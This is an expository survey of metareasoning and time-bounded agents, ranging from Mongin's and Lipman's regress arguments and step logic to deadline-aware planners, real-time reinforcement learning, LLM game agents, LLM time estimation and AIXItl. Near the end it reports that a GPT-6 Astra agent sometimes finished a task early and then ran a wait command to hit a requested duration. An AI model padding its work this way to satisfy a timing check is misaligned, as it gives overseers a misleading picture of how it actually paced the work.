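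If planning takes at least as long as the work it organises, the total time grows without limit as an agent adds levels of planning. The agent then has no reason to plan, because a plan can save at most the time the work would take. This may be common, because Russell and Subramanian think that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem.

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, also appeals to converging series. Some defenders of optimisation dismiss the regress because nobody could think through infinitely many stages, and he replies that the stages might all fit into a finite time if they get shorter quickly enough. But a plan has to come before the work it organises, so with infinitely many levels every plan has another before it. Even if the total time is finite, the woman has no first plan to start from and can begin only at a level she has not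 planned.

### A firm that keeps replacing its rule

The decision at each level may also reverse the one reached at the level below. Mongin shows this with a simplified version of the model he developed with Walliser, in which a firm sets its output according to the wage it pays. Suppose the wage is either 10 or 20, and the best output is 100 units when the wage is 10 and 60 when it is 20. The firm has to pay programmers to work out its rule for setting output, and Mongin assumes that a rule with more distinct outputs costs more. Suppose a rule with two outputs costs 5 and a rule with one costs 1.

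If the wage is 10, the firm does better with the rule "always make 100", which gives the same output and saves 4. If the wage is 20, it does better with "always make 60". But choosing between these simple rules according to the wage requires a higher-level rule that again distinguishes two cases. The firm has the same reason to replace that rule with a simpler one, and so on forever. Mongin proves that under his assumption the sequence never settles unless the best output is the same at every wage.

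In this example the firm makes 100 units at the lower wage whichever level it reasons at, and only the rule it is supposed to follow changes. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt that optimisation can justify itself, but no reason to expect the firm to choose the wrong output. The result depends on the same wage affecting costs at every level. Mongin describes it as part of an argument, not an impossibility theorem.

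### Lipman's complete list of options

Mongin thinks some infinite regresses are harmless. For example, game theorists often assume that all players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever, but they can restate this assumption without mentioning infinity. He counts a regress of decisions as harmless if, from some level on, every level recommends the same thing.

Lipman looks for a level at which a model of the agent's situation needs no further additions. In his example, an agent can take 100 dollars or the value of a complicated formula, which might be nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars otherwise. The agent doesn't know whether the number is prime, so a complete model has to include ways of finding out, such as running a test on a computer. She may not know how long the test will take or whether her computer can run it, so the model also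 has to include ways of finding that out, such as buying a book of algorithms.

Lipman asks whether this list of options can ever be complete. A complete list already contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options on it. Mathematicians call such a list a fixed point, because adding those ways to the list leaves it unchanged. If one exists, the agent can take whichever option on it seems best to her, because any method of reconsidering that choice was already among the options.

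Adding levels 1, 2, 3 and so on does not always produce a complete list, even after infinitely many of them. The agent might follow a procedure that runs a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, then one from level 3, and so on without end. Because this procedure uses every level, it belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore adds another level after all the numbered ones, then another after that, using the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. He proves that further levels eventually add nothing new.

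The proof requires a limit on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty one computation can resolve. The limit can even be infinite, but without one there would be too many possible computations for any description of her uncertainty to cover. Lipman also assumes that adding options to the model doesn't change how the agent sees the existing ones. The numbered levels are enough if the number of steps is limited and each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of her uncertainty. Lipman considers a limit on steps appropriate when the agent has a deadline and every computation takes at least some minimum time, so a real computer with a deadline probably meets these conditions.

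The economist modelling Lipman's agent, rather than the agent herself, has to work through the levels to make sure that the model leaves nothing out. This removes the inconsistency in describing an agent as both limited and optimising, but it doesn't help the agent choose well. The theorem proves that a complete list exists but gives no way to find it, and possibly no program could compute it. The agent also judges her options by what Lipman calls her "gut-level" view, before any computation. If she wrongly believes that the test for primes is slow, she may take the 100 dollars, and this choice is optimal in Lipman's model because it seemed best to her.

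### Leaving the choice to a designer

Russell and Subramanian consider an agent that tries to optimise its thinking for a single decision. They find it hard to see how such an agent could justify anything less than the best series of computations, even if finding that series takes a huge amount of computation. Bounded optimality avoids this problem because it applies to the whole program, which runs as written and does not have to justify each computation before starting it.

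As with the mail sorter, the designer's work can save more time over many decisions than it took. If a designer spends 5,000 minutes on a program that saves 30 minutes per decision, the time saved exceeds the time spent after 167 decisions.

The designer, though, also has to decide how long to keep looking for a better program. Bounded optimality still holds as a standard, because whether a program is the best one for its machine does not depend on how anyone found it. But a designer who wants to optimise that search is back at step 3.

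### Stopping at a rule

Other writers accept that deliberation has to start from something the agent has not deliberated about. The economist Leif Johansen wrote in 1977 that at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds. Conlisk advises economists to model the cost of deliberating about a problem and, at least at first, to ignore the cost of deliberating about that cost. He acknowledges that if people cannot find the best decision, it is unclear why they could find the best amount of effort to spend on it, which is often a more complicated problem.

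Conlisk answers that people might learn the right amount of thinking from experience. They would have to face a series of problems for which the same effort is always best, and settle on that effort in practice. He calls these conditions delicate. For example, the learned rule that Callaway, Gul and colleagues tested needed about 10,000 practice problems of the same kind.

A rule always ends the regress, but the rule may be a bad one. Mongin's firm could optimise up to some level and then keep whatever rule it had reached, but Mongin concedes that such a routine may be grossly inefficient. The philosopher Jon Elster proposes that at some level the agent should stop deliberating and act, by satisficing. Thorstad objects that a satisficer still needs an aspiration level and an order in which to examine the options, and can deliberate about both.

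### Rational without having deliberated

Step 3 rests on the unstated assumption that the agent can deliberate for the best length of time, as step 2 requires, only by first working out what that length is. But a chess player can stop thinking at the right moment out of habit. Gilbert Ryle made a related point in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). If an act were intelligent only when intelligent planning came before it, the planning would need planning of its own, and nobody could do anything intelligent. Ryle concluded that intelligent action doesn't always need a plan.

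Thorstad develops this idea into a way of ending the regress without giving up optimisation. He separately evaluates the action, the deliberation about it and the deliberation about that deliberation, asking whether each was the best option at its own level. At the twelfth level, for example, the best option may be to do nothing, because thinking there would take too much effort and be too unreliable. This can be true without the woman establishing it, so she can start calculating how much to save.

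This view has the awkward consequence that someone can think rationally about how to think and still reach an irrational answer. Thorstad's example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take more effort than it is worth, so a sensible policy for when to check will miss some mistakes. Thorstad would count the policy as rational and the answer of 10 cents as irrational.

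These two verdicts are consistent, but they are more useful to someone judging the policy afterwards than to someone who has just thought of the answer "10 cents" and has to decide whether to check it.

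## Logics and planners that count their own running time

Nell is tied to a railway track, and Dudley has to work out how to save her and do it before a train arrives. The train gets closer with every inference he makes, and he has never rescued anyone before, so he can't judge from experience how long to think. *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then* (Nirkhe, Kraus and colleagues, 1997) has Dudley keep track of the time as he reasons. The time he spends thinking about how to plan counts against the deadline in the same way as the time he spends running. This avoids the infinite regress that would arise if he had to decide beforehand how long to think.

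### A proof during which the time changes

Many logics can represent time but not the time their own proofs take. *Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time* points out that such a logic would work equally well if its symbols for time stood for positions along a line. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, call this the "final tray" approach because it collects everything a reasoner could ever prove in one tray and ignores when each conclusion arrived. *Stop the World! I Want to Think!* argues that AI researchers were wrong not to treat planning as an action.

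In Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's step logic, the reasoner has a finite set of beliefs that changes with every tick of a clock. At each step it adds new observations and whatever follows from the previous step's beliefs by a single inference. It also reads the clock and adds the belief Now(i), meaning that the current step is i. Most beliefs carry over to the next step, but Now(i) doesn't.

Their main example is a man who reasons that he would know if he had a brother, and that he therefore has none. His rule is

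(Now(x) and not K(x − 1, B)) → not B

where B means "I have a brother" and K(x − 1, B) means that he believed B one step ago. The rule refers to the previous step because checking what one believes takes a step too. Suppose that at step 1 he also learns that his parents have two sons, which implies that he has a brother.

| Step | New beliefs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Now(1). My parents have two sons. If they have two sons, I have a brother. |
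| 2 | Now(2). I have a brother. At step 1 I did not believe that I had a brother. |
| 3 | Now(3). I have no brother. |
| 4 | Now(4). At step 3 I believed both that I had a brother and that I had none. |
| 5 | Now(5). I have a brother. |

At step 3 he applies his rule to what he believed at step 2 and contradicts himself. He notices this at step 4, and neither of the conflicting beliefs carries over to step 5. He can derive "I have a brother" again from what he knows about his parents, but he can't rederive "I have no brother", because he could do that only if he hadn't believed one step earlier that he had a brother.

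Classical logic is monotonic, so further premises and reasoning never remove a conclusion. Step logic is nonmonotonic, as when the man loses Now(1) at step 2 and "I have no brother" at step 5. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so his beliefs at step 3 would commit him to everything. In step logic, he draws consequences from a contradiction only one inference at a time, which gives him a chance to limit its effects. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis add that Dudley might do best to notice a contradiction and leave it alone rather than search for its source while the train approaches.

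The reasoner's conclusions can also depend on how he writes his rules. Classical logicians treat the rule above as equivalent to

Now(x) → (not K(x − 1, B) → not B)

With this version, the man derives at step 3 that if he did not believe at step 1 that he had a brother, he has none. He keeps this conditional at every later step, and its condition stays true because it refers only to what he believed at step 1. He therefore keeps concluding that he has no brother, whatever he learns later. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis had no general solution to this problem.

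Time spent reasoning can also be evidence. In a well-known puzzle, three wise men each have a white spot on their forehead. They know that at least one of them has a white spot, and each can see the others' foreheads but not his own. After a while, one of them infers from the others' silence that he has a white spot, because otherwise they would have worked out theirs by now. To infer this, he needs to know how long their reasoning should take. *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* models this in step logic.

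### Dudley's plan

Nirkhe and colleagues use active logic, an extension of step logic, to plan Nell's rescue. Dudley is 30 paces from her and the train will arrive at step 50. At every step he checks whether

Now + estimated time to complete and carry out the plan ≤ 50

His first plan, at step 1, is to pull her off the track. At step 2 he estimates that this will take two steps, one to settle when to do it and one to pull, and realises that he has to untie her first. At step 3 the estimate rises to seven steps, and he adds running to the track to the plan. The plan still looks feasible, and he keeps refining it and carrying it out until he saves her at step 42.

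The check at step 3 compared 3 + 7 with 50, although Dudley had not yet counted the run. His early estimates are too low because they cover only the actions already in the plan. To avoid the regress, Nirkhe and colleagues also leave out any future time spent on choosing between plans. That time counts only after Dudley has spent it, when Now has moved closer to 50, so he may spend a long time on a plan before he finds out that it is hopeless.

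Sometimes the rescuer can allow for what he doesn't know. From a distance he can't see how the villain tied the ropes. Two kinds of knot would take 2 steps to untie, and cutting the ropes would take 8. He plans to look at the knot when he arrives, brings a knife in case he needs it, and allows 8 steps.

At each step in these logics, the reasoner draws every available one-step conclusion, whether there are three or three million, so a step does not take a fixed number of seconds. When Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis ran their simplest step logic on a personal computer of the time, the program slowed down badly after a few steps because so many theorems had accumulated. Dudley could not tell the time by counting steps if each one took longer than the last. Nirkhe and colleagues therefore propose a small short-term memory and a limit on the number of inferences per step.

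### Plans that expire during the search

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. It typically keeps a list of partial plans and extends them one action at a time. Most planners assume that the first action starts at time zero, as if the search took no time.

A planner that takes time to run should plan from the state the agent will be in when planning ends. For example, a drone that flies at 10 metres a second and needs 3 seconds to plan a path should plan from a point 30 metres ahead. If its designer instead penalised it for each second of planning, it would plan for less time, but its path would still begin at a place it had already left.

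A planner seldom knows how long its search will take. One solution is to allow a fixed time for planning and treat every deadline as earlier by that amount. Engineers used this method in a planner for controlling printers, where most problems were about equally hard. If the allowance is too short, the planner may not finish in time, and if it is too long, the planner may reject plans that would have worked.

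*Temporal Planning while the Clock Ticks* (Cashmore, Coles and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that updates the time as it searches. For each partial plan, it calculates the latest time the first action could start without making a later action miss its deadline. Once that time has passed, the planner discards the plan. It also updates its partial plans when a scheduled event, such as a shop closing, occurs during the search.

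Cashmore and colleagues tested the planner on 300 problems in which robots carry parts between machines to fill an order. The version that only discarded expired plans solved 46. An otherwise similar planner solved 6 when allowed one second for planning, 29 with two seconds and 16 with three, because the third second used up time that the robots needed. They also tried predicting which partial plans would expire before the search could complete them. This didn't help on the robot problems, where the two versions that did so solved 46 and 42.

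### Dividing search time among partial plans

Suppose two partial plans each need five more minutes of search, and both expire in six. A planner that alternates between them will complete neither, while one that works on only one of them will finish it with a minute to spare. Discarding expired plans doesn't help, because both plans expire at the same time.

Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019), in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, turn this into a formal problem. A planner has n partial plans and one processor. For each plan i there is a probability Mᵢ(t) that the planner will complete it within t minutes of work on that plan, and a probability distribution over its deadline. The planner may learn the exact deadline only on completing the plan, since the last action it adds might be catching a bus. The aim is to divide the time so as to maximise the probability of completing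 at least one plan before its deadline. If the deadlines are known and the plans are independent, this probability is

1 − (1 − M₁(t₁)) · (1 − M₂(t₂)) · … · (1 − Mₙ(tₙ))

where tᵢ is the time the planner spends on plan i before its deadline.

Suppose ten minutes remain. Plan A needs 6 minutes of work and then has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. Plans B and C need 5 minutes each and have chances of 25 and 20 per cent. If the planner starts with A, the most promising plan, it won't have time for another, so its chance of success is 30 per cent. If it works on B and then C, its chance is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8, or 40 per cent.

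This resembles the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Search time corresponds to weight, and the chance of success corresponds to value. Shperberg and colleagues use this resemblance to prove that their problem is NP-hard even when every deadline is known, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. The problem is even harder when deadlines are uncertain, and the researchers could calculate the best policy for only a few of their smallest cases.

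Solving a problem like this would take a planner too long, so Shperberg and colleagues propose a simple rule. For each plan, the planner estimates the chance of success per minute of work, taking the possible deadlines into account. It works briefly on the plan with the highest rate and then chooses again. In simulations, this rule succeeded in 77 per cent of runs on average. Always working on the most promising plan succeeded in 52 per cent, and giving every plan equal turns succeeded in 36 per cent, slightly worse than choosing at random. The researchers had also included a bonus for plans with early expected deadlines, but the rule did best without it.

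### Acting before the plan is complete

Dudley could start running towards the track before deciding how to untie Nell, but Cashmore and colleagues' planner had to complete a plan before carrying out any of it. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that can act while they plan.

In their example, a traveller has to reach terminal C of an airport within 30 minutes. A train leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22, but she has a 20 per cent chance of then needing a 10-minute bus ride. Calling a taxi takes 2 minutes, the drive takes 20, and paying takes either 1 or 10, with equal probability. She needs 8 minutes of thought to complete the train plan, and either 4 or 8, with equal probability, to complete the taxi plan.

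If she has to complete a plan before acting, she will miss the train. She has to call the taxi by minute 7, so she succeeds only if planning takes 4 minutes and paying takes 1, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If she can act before she finishes planning, she should think about the taxi for 4 minutes. With probability 0.25 she finds that it will get her there in time, and she calls it. Otherwise she boards the train and plans the rest of the journey on the way, arriving on time with probability 0.8. Her overall chance of arriving on time is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. She will be on a moving train when she finishes planning, so a plan that starts from home would be useless.

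Acting early also rules out other plans. Once she is on the train, she can't get back in time to take the taxi, and her four minutes of thought about it are wasted. Elboher and colleagues prove that, when the deadlines are known, there is always a best policy that delays each action as long as possible without making the plan late. The agent can use the delay to search for plans that the action would rule out. Finding the best policy is again NP-hard.

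In tests of several simpler methods on a sliding-tile puzzle with a deadline, planners that had to complete a plan before moving did worse as the moves took longer, while those that could move early coped better. The tests used statistics from earlier searches and did not run a full planner.

In *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) built a planner that can start acting before it finishes searching. They found that the earlier model's estimates of whether a partial plan would succeed were too optimistic. A bad estimate wastes a little time when a planner is only searching, but acting on one may make the goal unreachable. Their planner therefore acts early only if it has explored the action's consequences to some extent and acting raises the estimated chance of success by more than a set margin. These conditions roughly account for the value of further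 computation, which may show that the action is a mistake.

On the robot problems, the new planner had the greatest advantage when the simulated processor was slow. The advantage shrank with a fast processor, and Coles and colleagues expect that completing a plan before acting could be better in that case. They suggest using their method for robots in space, whose processors are typically at least ten times slower than computers on Earth. But they measured time by the number of partial plans the planner extended, so they didn't count the time the planner spent deciding whether to act. On a real robot, that time would also count against the deadline.

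### How often to reconsider a plan

These planners know in advance which outside events will occur and when. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette created Tileworld in 1990 to study agents in a less predictable world. Tileworld is a simulated grid where an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear over time. The agent has to decide how often to stop and reconsider its plan.

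In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which carry out a whole plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents when it changed quickly. If a hole is ten squares away and reconsidering takes as long as moving one square, a bold agent reaches the hole in ten steps and a cautious one in about twenty. When holes last for hundreds of steps, the cautious agent wastes half its time. When they often disappear within ten steps, the bold agent spends much of its time walking towards holes that no longer exist. Kinny and Georgeff also found that a bold agent did better if it reconsidered whenever its target disappeared.

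## Experiments with agents that must think in real time

Kinny and Georgeff decided in advance how often each Tileworld agent would reconsider its plan. An agent can also learn how to use its time through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to earn more of them. Most of this training is turn-based, so slowness never reduces the agent's reward. Several groups have now trained and tested agents in environments that keep changing while the agents think.

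### The action already under way

Reinforcement learning usually treats the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken there. If s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state, the probability of one turn-based step is

p(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s)

where π is the policy and p describes how the environment responds. The agent computes a from s, and a takes effect while the world is still in s.

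In Ramstedt and Pal's real-time version, the previously chosen action takes effect while the agent picks the next one:

p(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s, a)

Here action a is already under way, and the agent is now choosing a′, which will take effect in s′. The policy must take both s and a as input, because together they determine which states may come next.

Suppose a car is one metre to the right of the middle of its lane and is already steering one metre to the left. A policy whose only input is the car's position will steer another metre to the left, leaving the car a metre too far left. If it keeps correcting by the car's distance from the middle, the car will weave from side to side forever. If the policy's input also includes the pending correction, it will steer straight ahead.

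Ramstedt and Pal tested a leading algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, on simulated robots that had to act in real time, with the pending action added to the state. It did worse than in the turn-based versions of the same tasks. The algorithm had to learn from data that each action takes effect after a one-step delay, so it needed two updates to learn what had taken one in the turn-based versions. Ramstedt and Pal built the delay into their own algorithm, which learned faster and earned more reward in real time than Soft Actor-Critic. On four of the six robot tasks, it even did better in real time than Soft Actor-Critic did in the turn-based versions. They suggest this was because it used a single neural network both to choose actions and to evaluate them, which is a separate improvement from handling the delay.

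### Slow networks and missed steps

Large neural networks often need more than one step to choose an action. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, analyse how much this slowness costs. They measure regret, the reward an agent misses compared with one that takes the best action at every step, and divide it into three parts:

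total regret = regret from learning + regret from inaction + regret from delay

Regret from learning comes from the mistakes an agent makes while it finds out what works. Even a turn-based agent has this regret, but a good learner makes fewer mistakes over time, so its average loss per second shrinks towards zero.

Regret from inaction builds up on steps when the agent has no action ready and the environment applies a default. If a game runs at 60 frames a second and the network needs half a second per action, the agent acts on one frame in 30 and the environment applies the default on the other 29. In the worst case, where the default is always a bad choice, this regret keeps building up at the same rate no matter how long the agent learns.

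Riemer and colleagues address this by running several copies of the network at staggered times. With 30 copies, each starting a sixtieth of a second after the last, one copy finishes on every frame. If they all started together, their actions would arrive together and overwrite one another. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the time the network takes to run.

Staggering does nothing about delay, since each action still responds to a frame that is half a second old. In the worst case, the loss from delay grows with

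1 − p^k

where k is the number of steps that pass during the computation, and p is the probability of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. If p is 1, the agent can work out where the world will be, and the delay costs nothing. Over 30 steps, the expression is 0.26 if p is 0.99 and 0.96 if p is 0.9. Ramstedt and Pal's method of showing the policy its pending action doesn't work here, because the other copies are still computing most of the actions that will come first.

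Riemer and colleagues tested this on Game Boy and Atari games running at normal speed. In Tetris, networks with a million or more parameters did no better than random play when they computed one action at a time. Staggered copies did much better, even with about a billion parameters. In Krull, a predictable Atari game, the agents scored higher than humans despite long delays, but in Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, delays made it very hard to maintain human-level play. Each copy had its own processor core, so we can't tell from these experiments how well the method works with less hardware, when the copies share one chip and its memory.

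### A fast thread and a slow thread

Language models that reason in writing can take minutes to choose an action. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests them on three games in a system called Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of moving cars. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear. In Overcooked, the player prepares soup with a partner who acts independently.

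The game advances one step each time the agent writes a fixed number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent has no action ready, the player keeps moving in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands idle. Measuring time in tokens makes the results independent of the computer's speed.

Wen and colleagues first tried two kinds of agent. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which writes fairly little, and chose a move within each step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned for as long as it needed and then returned a series of moves. They then designed AgileThinker, which runs both models at once, with R1 in a slow thread that keeps planning across many steps and V3 in a fast thread. Near the end of each step, the fast thread reads the latest state and the slow thread's unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move.

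In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself. The planning agent recognised the trap but hit a wall because it was reasoning about a position the snake had already left. AgileThinker avoided both mistakes and headed for a safer apple.

Wen and colleagues scored the agents from 0 to 1. When they cut each step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's average score across the games fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. Time pressure did not affect the reactive agent, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Two threads did not always score higher than one, for example in Snake at medium difficulty.

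| Tokens per step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The planning agent on its own did best when steps were longest, and the reactive agent on its own did best when they were shortest. The designer also has to decide how many of each step's tokens to give the fast thread. With steps of 8,000 tokens, the best allowance was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

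AgileThinker also came first in all three games when Wen and colleagues measured time in minutes instead of tokens. Each step lasted six minutes, roughly how long DeepSeek's service took to write 8,000 tokens. The test supports using tokens in place of seconds, but only for a very slow world, since a game of 100 steps takes ten hours at that pace.

### Training under rising time pressure

AgileThinker divides its time between thinking and acting in fixed proportions, although the best division changes from moment to moment. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to choose when to stop thinking. They used two games, Snake and Frogger (in which a frog crosses a busy road), each with three tasks for training and an unfamiliar one for testing. The tests used intervals of 50 to 400 tokens between steps. The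 longest was a tenth of the shortest interval that Wen and colleagues had used.

They trained one agent in the usual turn-based loop and then tested it in the real-time loop, which used a null action whenever the agent wasn't ready. As the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50, this agent lost at least 97 per cent of its reward on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

Their new method changes the training in three ways. The agent practises in the real-time loop, so thinking for too long can reduce its reward. It also receives each new state as soon as the game produces it, even mid-reasoning. Agents normally receive a new state only after they act, which causes the stale state problem. Finally, training starts at a slow pace of 1,600 tokens per game step and speeds up on a fixed schedule. If the target is 50 tokens, the interval shrinks by about a fifth every 40 training steps, over 640 training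 steps in total.

When the time limit was tightened from 400 tokens to 50, the new method lost 18 per cent of its reward on familiar tasks and 31 per cent on unfamiliar ones. AgileThinker, built on the turn-based agent, lost 60 and 52 per cent. The closest competitor, S1, also trained under time limits but had to cut its reasoning short and act in every interval. It lost 43 and 54 per cent. An agent that never reasoned lost nothing, but even at 50 tokens it did no better than S1 or the new method.

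Schneider and colleagues added the changes one at a time to measure the effect of each on Snake. The table gives the share of the possible reward the agent earned.

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | Unfamiliar task, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + practice in real time | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
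| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + rising time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practice in real time made the largest difference overall. Seeing new states during reasoning helped mostly at 200 tokens, while raising the pressure gradually helped most on familiar tasks at 100 and 50 tokens. On the unfamiliar task at 50 tokens, the gradual schedule added only 0.03. The researchers did not test the later changes alone, so these gains may depend on the order in which the changes were added.

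They also examined how the agents failed on the unfamiliar Frogger task, a round trip across the road. At 50 tokens per step, the turn-based agent lost every game because a car hit it while it was still reasoning. S1 always moved in time, but it made a fatal move in 76 per cent of games and won the other 24 per cent. The new method won 69 per cent, was hit while reasoning in 19 per cent and made a fatal move in 12 per cent. At 400 tokens per step, S1 won 97 per cent of games and the new method won 95 per cent, so choosing when to think was an advantage only when time was short.

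At 50 tokens, the turn-based agent hardly ever got to move, so its failures are weak evidence of how well it understood the game. At 400 tokens, it won 49 per cent of games and never made a fatal move, losing the rest while it was still reasoning. Its understanding of the game had carried over to the real-time environment, but it had not learned when to stop reasoning.

These experiments cover one small model and two games on small grids. The gradual schedule also requires an environment whose speed the trainer can control, so it couldn't be used to train a robot to cross a road in real traffic. Measuring time in tokens leaves out the time a model needs to read each new state. Wen and colleagues treat this time as negligible for long outputs, but it probably matters more when a step lasts only 50 tokens.

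### Larger models in live and paused games

Much stronger models have the same difficulty when researchers measure time in seconds. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested them on 100 small visual games that can run at normal speed, run more slowly, or pause until the model acts. In one game, the player has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The table gives the percentage of games that GPT-6 Astra solved at two levels of reasoning effort.

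| Speed of the game | Low effort | Very high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 9 |
| 64 times slower | 42 | 57 |
| Paused while the model thinks | 58 | 75 |

Since the model and the games stayed the same, most of the model's failures at normal speed came from slowness. Reasoning for longer raised its score by 17 points when the game paused during the reasoning, but by only one point when the game kept running. One of the human authors solved nine of a random sample of 20 games at normal speed.

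When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, it solved 31 per cent of the games at normal speed, up from 9 per cent without code. In the keyboard game, it wrote a script that found the moving keys in screenshots and clicked them within a fifth of a second, so the script could act while the model thought. This works only if the model can anticipate what the program must respond to. Wen and colleagues had also let DeepSeek-R1 write code to play their games. Its programs did well in Freeway, where a simple search finds a safe route, if the model had enough time to write them, but they did poorly in Snake and Overcooked.

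A policy's score in an environment that pauses while it computes can therefore greatly overstate how well it will do in one that keeps running. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) raises the same concern about tests that pause a game while a model responds. In its own games, the model's last input stays active, so Mario may keep running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump.

### Can a language model tell how long it will take?

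Dudley read the clock at every step of his reasoning, but a language model has no built-in clock and receives only text while it writes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor and 20 on a home computer. The text does not show which machine the model is running on.

Garikaparthi asked models how many seconds various tasks would take them, then timed the work. GPT-5 typically overestimated by a factor of six, and GPT-4o by a factor of nearly four. He also gave them 11 pairs of tasks in which the harder-looking task was quicker. GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two pairs, apparently because it judged by difficulty.

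Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, reached a more positive conclusion. They gave models two finished answers, with a statement that the same model had written both at a constant speed. The models picked the answer that took longer in 67 to 92 per cent of cases, and in 93 to 100 per cent when also given the token counts. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues' models could compare the lengths of finished texts, whereas Garikaparthi's had to predict how much they would write. Even if a model predicts the length correctly, it needs its machine's speed to work out the time in seconds.

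Many agents can now look up the time, but they don't always do so. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents that resumed conversations after a gap. The agents checked a clock in 158 of 210 responses when the user's message left out the date, and in 30 of 210 when it included the date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that 18 models often failed to account for the time between messages when deciding whether to use a tool, so they relied too much or too little on what they had found earlier.

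A clock also helps an agent much more with measuring how long its work took than with predicting how long it will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested three recent agents on 222 tasks, including programming and research. The agents usually overestimated how long a task would take, and their typical error ranged from a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1 to a factor of 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a smaller set of finished tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of how long it had taken were typically within about 7 per cent, because the record of its work contained timestamps and other clues. Without those clues, its estimates were wrong by a factor of more than five.

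Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told the agents how long to work. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 per cent. But in 14 of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish early and then ran a command to wait. By waiting, an agent can keep to a schedule without being able to predict how long its work will take. It would need that ability to judge whether another minute of thought is worthwhile.

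## Universal agents with limited time and memory

An agent that weighs the value of another minute of thought must include its own running time in its model of the world. Theorists have defined several universal agents, which should do well across all computable environments, but most of the definitions omit running time.

The best known universal agent is AIXI. It considers every program that could be producing its percepts and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so ten extra bits make an environment about a thousand times less probable. It rules out the programs that its percepts contradict and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

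That average doesn't account for computing time, and no program can compute AIXI's choice exactly. An algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but Hutter points out that nobody can be sure when it has settled. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) conclude that an actual AIXI would compute forever and never act.

### AIXItl

To get an agent that a computer could run, Hutter first considered only environments that short, fast programs can compute. The resulting agent outperforms agents that search every possible future, but a chess program that works like that plays very badly in any reasonable time. He therefore restricted the agents instead. AIXItl considers every agent program that is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per cycle. Each program has to output an action and an estimate of the reward it will go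 on to earn. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, go through all strings of a fixed length and keep those that prove, for some program, that it never overrates itself.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to t steps. If a program doesn't finish, set its estimate to zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, read the next percept and return to step 3.

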